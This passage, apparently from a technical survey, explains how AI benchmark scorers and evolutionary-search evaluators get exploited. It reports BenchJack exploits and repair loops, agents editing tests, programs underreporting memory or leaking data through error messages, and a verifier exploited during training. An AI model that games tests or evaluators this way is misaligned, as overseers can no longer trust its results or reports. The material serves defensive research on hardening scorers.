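Systematic errors on familiar candidates are the hardest to handle. Wahi gives the example of a scorer that overrates a worthless output that makes up half of what the generator produces. Caution would not flag that output as unusual, and the models in an ensemble trained on the same data might all score it highly. Calibration labels would reveal the problem, but the best setting HedgeTune could then find is drawing a single candidate.

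## How can the scorer be tested and repaired while the search runs?

If a scorer is systematically wrong about familiar candidates, changing the selection rule helps little. Someone has to find and fix the flaw, preferably before the search uses up its budget exploiting it.

### How easily automatic scorers break

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests scorers by attacking them. Its tool, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to audit benchmarks that score AI agents on tasks such as fixing software or using a web browser. BenchJack works out how a benchmark calculates its scores, looks for eight kinds of flaw, and builds an exploit meant to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks. The exploit must go through the official procedure and use only information and actions available to a model during the test.

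BenchJack built a working exploit for each of the ten benchmarks it audited, and on nine of them the exploit got a nearly perfect score. It also found 219 distinct flaws. Most affected either a single task or every task, and one flaw that affects every task does more damage than dozens of flaws in single tasks. The exploits most often succeeded because the evaluator shared a working environment with the agent or relied on output the agent could alter. Evolutionary program search is prone to both problems because its scorer has to run the candidate's code.

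The team published an earlier audit of eight benchmarks in April 2026. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the team's exploits scored 100% on five benchmarks, roughly 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld. The OSWorld exploit in the May paper scored above 90%, so the April figure probably understated how exploitable that benchmark was.

Both audits show what an agent can achieve when it tries to break a scorer. They don't show how often an ordinary search would find the same exploits, but a long search that keeps only the highest-scoring candidates resembles a deliberate attack more than a single honest attempt does.

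### Repairing a scorer and attacking it again

Wang and colleagues also used BenchJack to repair benchmarks:

1. BenchJack audits the benchmark and builds an exploit.
2. A second coding agent reads the exploit and the list of flaws, and patches the benchmark.
3. BenchJack audits the patched version and tries to build a new exploit.
4. The loop ends when BenchJack fails, or when the remaining flaws would require a redesign.

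Rerunning an old exploit is a poor test of a repair. After one round of patches, the original exploits almost stopped working, but when BenchJack attacked again, it could still exploit most of the benchmarks. Only four patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half.

Three rounds of repairs reduced the exploitable share of tasks from nearly 100% to under 10% on four benchmarks, and to zero on two of them, WebArena and OSWorld. All four already isolated the agent from the evaluator and used structured output that is hard to fake. Where the agent and the evaluator ran in the same process, patches didn't help much, because the agent could get around them. BenchJack found no remaining exploits in WebArena or OSWorld, but a stronger attacker might, as the rise in OSWorld's figure between April and May suggests.

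Before starting a search, someone could run the same loop on their own scorer. The loop goes further than AlphaEvolve's critique agent, which scans a setup for known patterns, because it requires a working exploit.

### Protecting the scorer during the run

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* and *Evaluator implementation patterns* give practical advice to AlphaEvolve users. Neither document gives success rates, so the measures below are advice rather than tested remedies.

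#### Checks before scoring

The scorer first decides whether to run a program by checking that it compiles and scanning its code for commands that can inspect the surrounding system or run text as code. These checks take little compute and catch some exploits before they run, but a fixed list of forbidden commands misses methods that nobody anticipated.

When the score is a weighted sum of several parts, the search may improve only the part that is easiest to raise. Google Cloud suggests adjusting the weights over two or three trial runs.

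#### Rejecting invalid programs

Next, the scorer tests whether the program is correct and satisfies the constraints. Google Cloud recommends a score such as −10,000 for failures, but it also recommends partial credit, so that a program that passes four out of five tests gets 0.8. Partial credit helps the search identify failed programs that are close to working, but it also lets a program make up for failed tests by scoring higher on something else.

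Suppose a program's score is its speed-up minus w times the share of tests it fails. A correct program that doubles the speed scores 2. A program that triples the speed but fails one test in five scores 3 − 0.2w, so the correct program wins only if w is above 5. If the faulty program were ten times as fast instead, w would have to be above 40. If there is no limit on how much speed a program can gain by being wrong, no fixed w is large enough to ensure that the correct program wins.

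To avoid this, the scorer can give invalid programs a score between −1 and 0, depending on how many tests they pass, and give every valid program a score above 0. The search can still learn from near misses, but they can never outrank a valid program. The ordering still depends on the quality of the tests, because an invalid program that passes all of them counts as valid.

#### Keeping the scorer out of reach

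Google Cloud also recommends checking that the code outside the editable section is unchanged, and keeping the scoring logic in a separate file that the language model can't see. There is some evidence that visibility matters. Buntz reports that METR found exploits in every attempt on certain research tasks where models could see the scoring function. Even when the function is hidden, though, a search can still find its flaws by chance.

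Error messages are an easily overlooked way for information to reach the model. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) describes an audit of 90 program-search runs in which the model received the error text from failed programs. In 120 of 131 failures, that text included the location of the evaluator's files, but no program tried to use it. In two runs, programs failed on purpose to send information back to the model. One simulated about 150 rules on data it had generated, then reported their ranking in an error message. The other reported its internal counters at the end of the official evaluation.

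Neither program sent back hidden test data or relied on a flaw in the score. But a program could have sent test data through the same channel, and later programs could have memorised it. A scorer can close this channel by returning a fixed error code instead of text that the program wrote.

Two further checks look for signs of cheating. The scorer can run each program twice on the same input to catch programs that rely on randomness. It can also flag any program that finishes in microseconds, because the program may have stored the answer. A program with a stored answer still passes the first check, and it can pass the second by wasting a little time.

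#### Validating the winners

Google's last recommendation is to use fixed random seeds during the search and test the winners on held-out data afterwards. Fixed seeds make scores repeatable, but a program that happens to suit those seeds keeps its advantage for the whole run. The final test should therefore use new seeds as well as new data.

### Held-out tests and language-model judges

Held-out tests are less useful for catching exploits than one might expect. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave three coding agents 154 hard programming problems in a folder where the agents could read and edit the tests. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten per problem. They also recorded edits to the test files, asked language models to judge each solution, and reviewed 27 suspicious cases by hand.

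Across the three agents, 14 submissions passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test:

| What the submission turned out to be | Number |
|---|---|
| Exploit of the tests | 7 |
| Shortcut that works only for some inputs | 3 |
| Honest solution that was too slow | 3 |
| Honest solution that missed an unusual case | 1 |

The held-out tests also failed to catch three of Claude Code's solutions, which used a shortcut that passed every test because the problem's tests covered too few kinds of input. Other submissions contained stored answers for a few tests but failed the visible tests anyway, so comparing visible and held-out results would not have identified them.

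The best judges made fewer mistakes. On problems with clear specifications, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one submission and had no known misses, and GPT-4.1 made no known errors. GPT-5 was right every time it judged a submission honest that had failed only the held-out tests. On ambiguous problems, where the tests were wrong or accepted only one of several valid answers, GPT-5 wrongly flagged two submissions and had two misses.

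These results are encouraging but rest on only 12 confirmed exploits among 308 submissions. The count would also leave out any exploit that no method flagged, although Gabor and colleagues spot-checked some unflagged solutions. Contest programs are also short, and Gabor and colleagues cite other work in which judges did much worse on larger software projects.

Held-out tests are still just as useful for measuring true quality. The four honest failures in the table are false alarms for someone counting exploits, but a user who wants a working program is right to reject all four. In the reverse case, Gemini edited a test script, which the researchers counted as an exploit, but its solution was correct. A search needs both a judge and held-out tests. The judge tries to determine how a program got its score, which helps in repairing the scorer, while the tests measure how well the program works,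 which helps in deciding whether to use it.

### Removing suspected exploits from the archive

A judge can also work during an evolutionary search, by keeping suspicious programs from becoming parents. An experiment on packing 26 circles used a small language model as the judge. It flagged about 8% of a strong model's programs in one setting and 17% in another, but none of a weaker model's. Without the judge, the strong model's searches produced impossible scores above ten billion.

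But the inspector didn't improve the final packings. With impossible scores removed, the best result without inspection was 2.63599 in both of the strong model's settings. With inspection, it was 2.63599 in one and 2.63110 in the other. The weaker model did slightly worse with inspection in both settings. Inspection used tokens that would otherwise have been used to generate more programs, and there were only two runs per setting. Circle packing may also be a poor test of inspection, since impossible scores there are easy to recognise and remove afterwards.

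The number of flagged programs doesn't show how often the inspector was right, and the inspector's two kinds of error differ greatly in how much harm they do. If it wrongly removes 1% of legitimate programs, the search wastes about 1% of its effort, though the loss is greater if those programs are the most original ones. If it misses an exploit, programs containing that exploit can fill the archive. Suppose one program in a hundred contains an exploit, and the inspector catches 95% of them. The chance that it misses at least one is 39% over 1,000 programs and over 99% over 10,000. It is likely to miss that program's children too, because they probably contain the same code.

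For this reason, people still need to read some of the winners. *Vulcan* (2025) used a language model to evolve rules for what a computer should remove from its cache. After fifty iterations, the evaluator reported gains of 3% to 5.1% over a simple baseline. Manual inspection found that all fifty programs had underreported their extra memory use, which accounted for part of the gain. The scorer had relied on the programs' own memory figures, though it could have measured memory use directly.

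Reading every candidate that sets a new best score is manageable because there are few of them. In a series of n independent draws, the expected number of new records is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is about 7.5 for a thousand draws and 9.8 for ten thousand. An evolutionary search may set more records because it improves on its earlier programs, but record-setters are still a small share of all candidates. If a reviewer finds an exploit, the user should repair the scorer and rescore the archive before continuing the search.

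### Spending more computation on verification

Some of the computation that would go to generating more candidates can instead go to scoring them more carefully. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a language model that compares two attempts at a task. An ordinary judge returns the model's most likely score, while this method averages all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives a 60% probability to a score of 4 and 40% to a score of 5, an ordinary judge returns 4 and this method returns 4.4.

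In one example, an ordinary judge scored a correct and an incorrect attempt 100 times on a five-point scale. It gave the correct one a higher score 12 times and tied them 88 times. With the averaged scores on a 20-point scale, the correct attempt scored higher 77 times and the incorrect one 23 times. Breaking the judge's ties at random would have given about 56 right answers, which is the fairer number to compare with 77.

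Kwok and colleagues tested three ways to improve the scores on Terminal-Bench, the benchmark of computer tasks. The table shows how often the model scored a successful attempt above a failed one.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Finer scale, from 1 to 20 score levels | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| More evaluations, from 1 to 16 | 74.7% | 77.4% |
| Three separate criteria instead of one | 75.2% to 76.4% | 78.3% |

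The criteria were whether the attempt met the specification, produced output in the right form, and logged no errors. Repeating the evaluation had diminishing returns, as it did for Buvanesh and colleagues, because averaging doesn't remove bias.

Comparing every pair of 20 candidates would take 190 comparisons. To save computation, the method places the candidates in a random circle and compares each with its neighbours, then compares the leaders with everyone else. With three leaders, this takes 74 comparisons.

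The method raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.1% to 86.5% by selecting among five GPT-5.5 attempts per task. Perfect selection would have reached 92.1%, so the method achieved 38% of the possible gain. On SWE-bench Verified, with one attempt from each of three models, it raised the success rate from an average of 76.1% to 78.2%, or 25% of the possible gain. The best of the three models reached 76.8% alone. The tests behind the SWE-bench Verified scores are themselves unreliable, and Buntz notes that OpenAI found flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it audited.

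With three to five candidates per task, rare exploits will seldom appear. These results therefore show that better scoring helps selection at this scale, but not that it would remain reliable in a search through thousands of candidates.

#### Combining weak verifiers

Several weak verifiers can sometimes replace one strong one. Suppose a generator writes a correct program 10% of the time, and each of three verifiers accepts 90% of correct programs and 30% of wrong ones. The search samples programs until one passes.

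| Verification | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Accuracy of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| All three, independent errors | 73% | 2.7% | 75% |
| All three, one wrong program in ten fools them all | 73% | 11% | 42% |

In the last row, each verifier still accepts 30% of wrong programs, and the rest of their errors are independent. Shared errors cancel most of the benefit of combining verifiers, as they do in ensembles of reward models. Adding a verifier that works differently, such as a test suite alongside a judge that reads the code, therefore helps more than adding a third judge with a similar prompt.

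### When the detector becomes part of the scorer

A serious objection to all of these detectors is that once a detector is used to decide which programs survive, it becomes part of the scorer. The search then selects for programs that pass both the original scorer and the detector, which include legitimate programs but also exploits that the detector can't recognise. This happens even if the language model has no information about the detector, because removing the exploits that the detector catches leaves only the exploits it misses.

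*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a related limit for reinforcement learning in which a model trains on a verifier's verdicts. The proof compares a world where every answer the verifier accepts is correct with one where some accepted answers are wrong. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both worlds, so the model trains in the same way and leaves the same record. No analysis of that record can determine which world is real, even if more verdicts are collected from the same verifier.

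They also trained a small language model to replace digits according to given rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying the hint always passed. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited every accepted answer for correctness and used the results to correct the training, 97.2% were correct. Auditing a random quarter of the accepted answers gave 95.2%.

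The experiment was artificial, since the exploit was in every prompt and the model had practised it beforehand. The audits were also always right, so they caught any exploit they checked. A language-model judge in the same role would make its own errors, which training could reinforce.

The proof explains why a scorer can't be tested with its own scores alone. It covers methods whose only information about correctness is the verifier's verdicts, so it doesn't show that judges are useless. A judge that reads the problem and the code has other information, as does a mathematician who knows that a score above a proven bound is impossible.

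The usual reply to the objection is to keep at least one measurement outside the loop and use it sparingly, because each result that affects the search weakens the guarantee that measured accuracy is close to true accuracy. Suppose a user has 1,000 held-out cases, and each check returns only "pass" or "fail". After k checks, the search could have responded in at most 2ᵏ ways. With 95% confidence, the bound that Bertran and colleagues used then limits the gap between the final program's measured and true accuracy to 4.7 percentage points after one check, 7.3 after ten and 19 after a hundred.

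That calculation covers only luck, but repeated checks also cause a problem when the outside measurement can't detect some exploits. Suppose a scorer has 20 loopholes, each of which lets an exploit beat every honest program, and the outside check catches exploits of all but one. The first winner uses one of the 20 at random, so it has a 5% chance of passing the check. If the user closes each loophole that the check reveals, the chance that an exploit has passed is 50% by the tenth check and 100% by the twentieth.

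The user has improved the scorer by closing up to 19 loopholes. But in this example, the first winner to pass the check is always an exploit, because honest programs can't win while any loophole remains. A check that has guided the repairs therefore can't also be used to validate the final winner. That requires a measurement that wasn't used in the repairs, such as new tests written by a different author or a review by someone who hasn't seen the earlier exploits.

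The search can use an exact check of the property the user wants as often as needed, because no candidate can pass without having that property. It can also use resource-intensive measurements if they are much more reliable than the scorer. Janus, for example, requires a real evaluation before a design can become a parent. But if that evaluation is a simulation, the user still needs a check outside the simulation.
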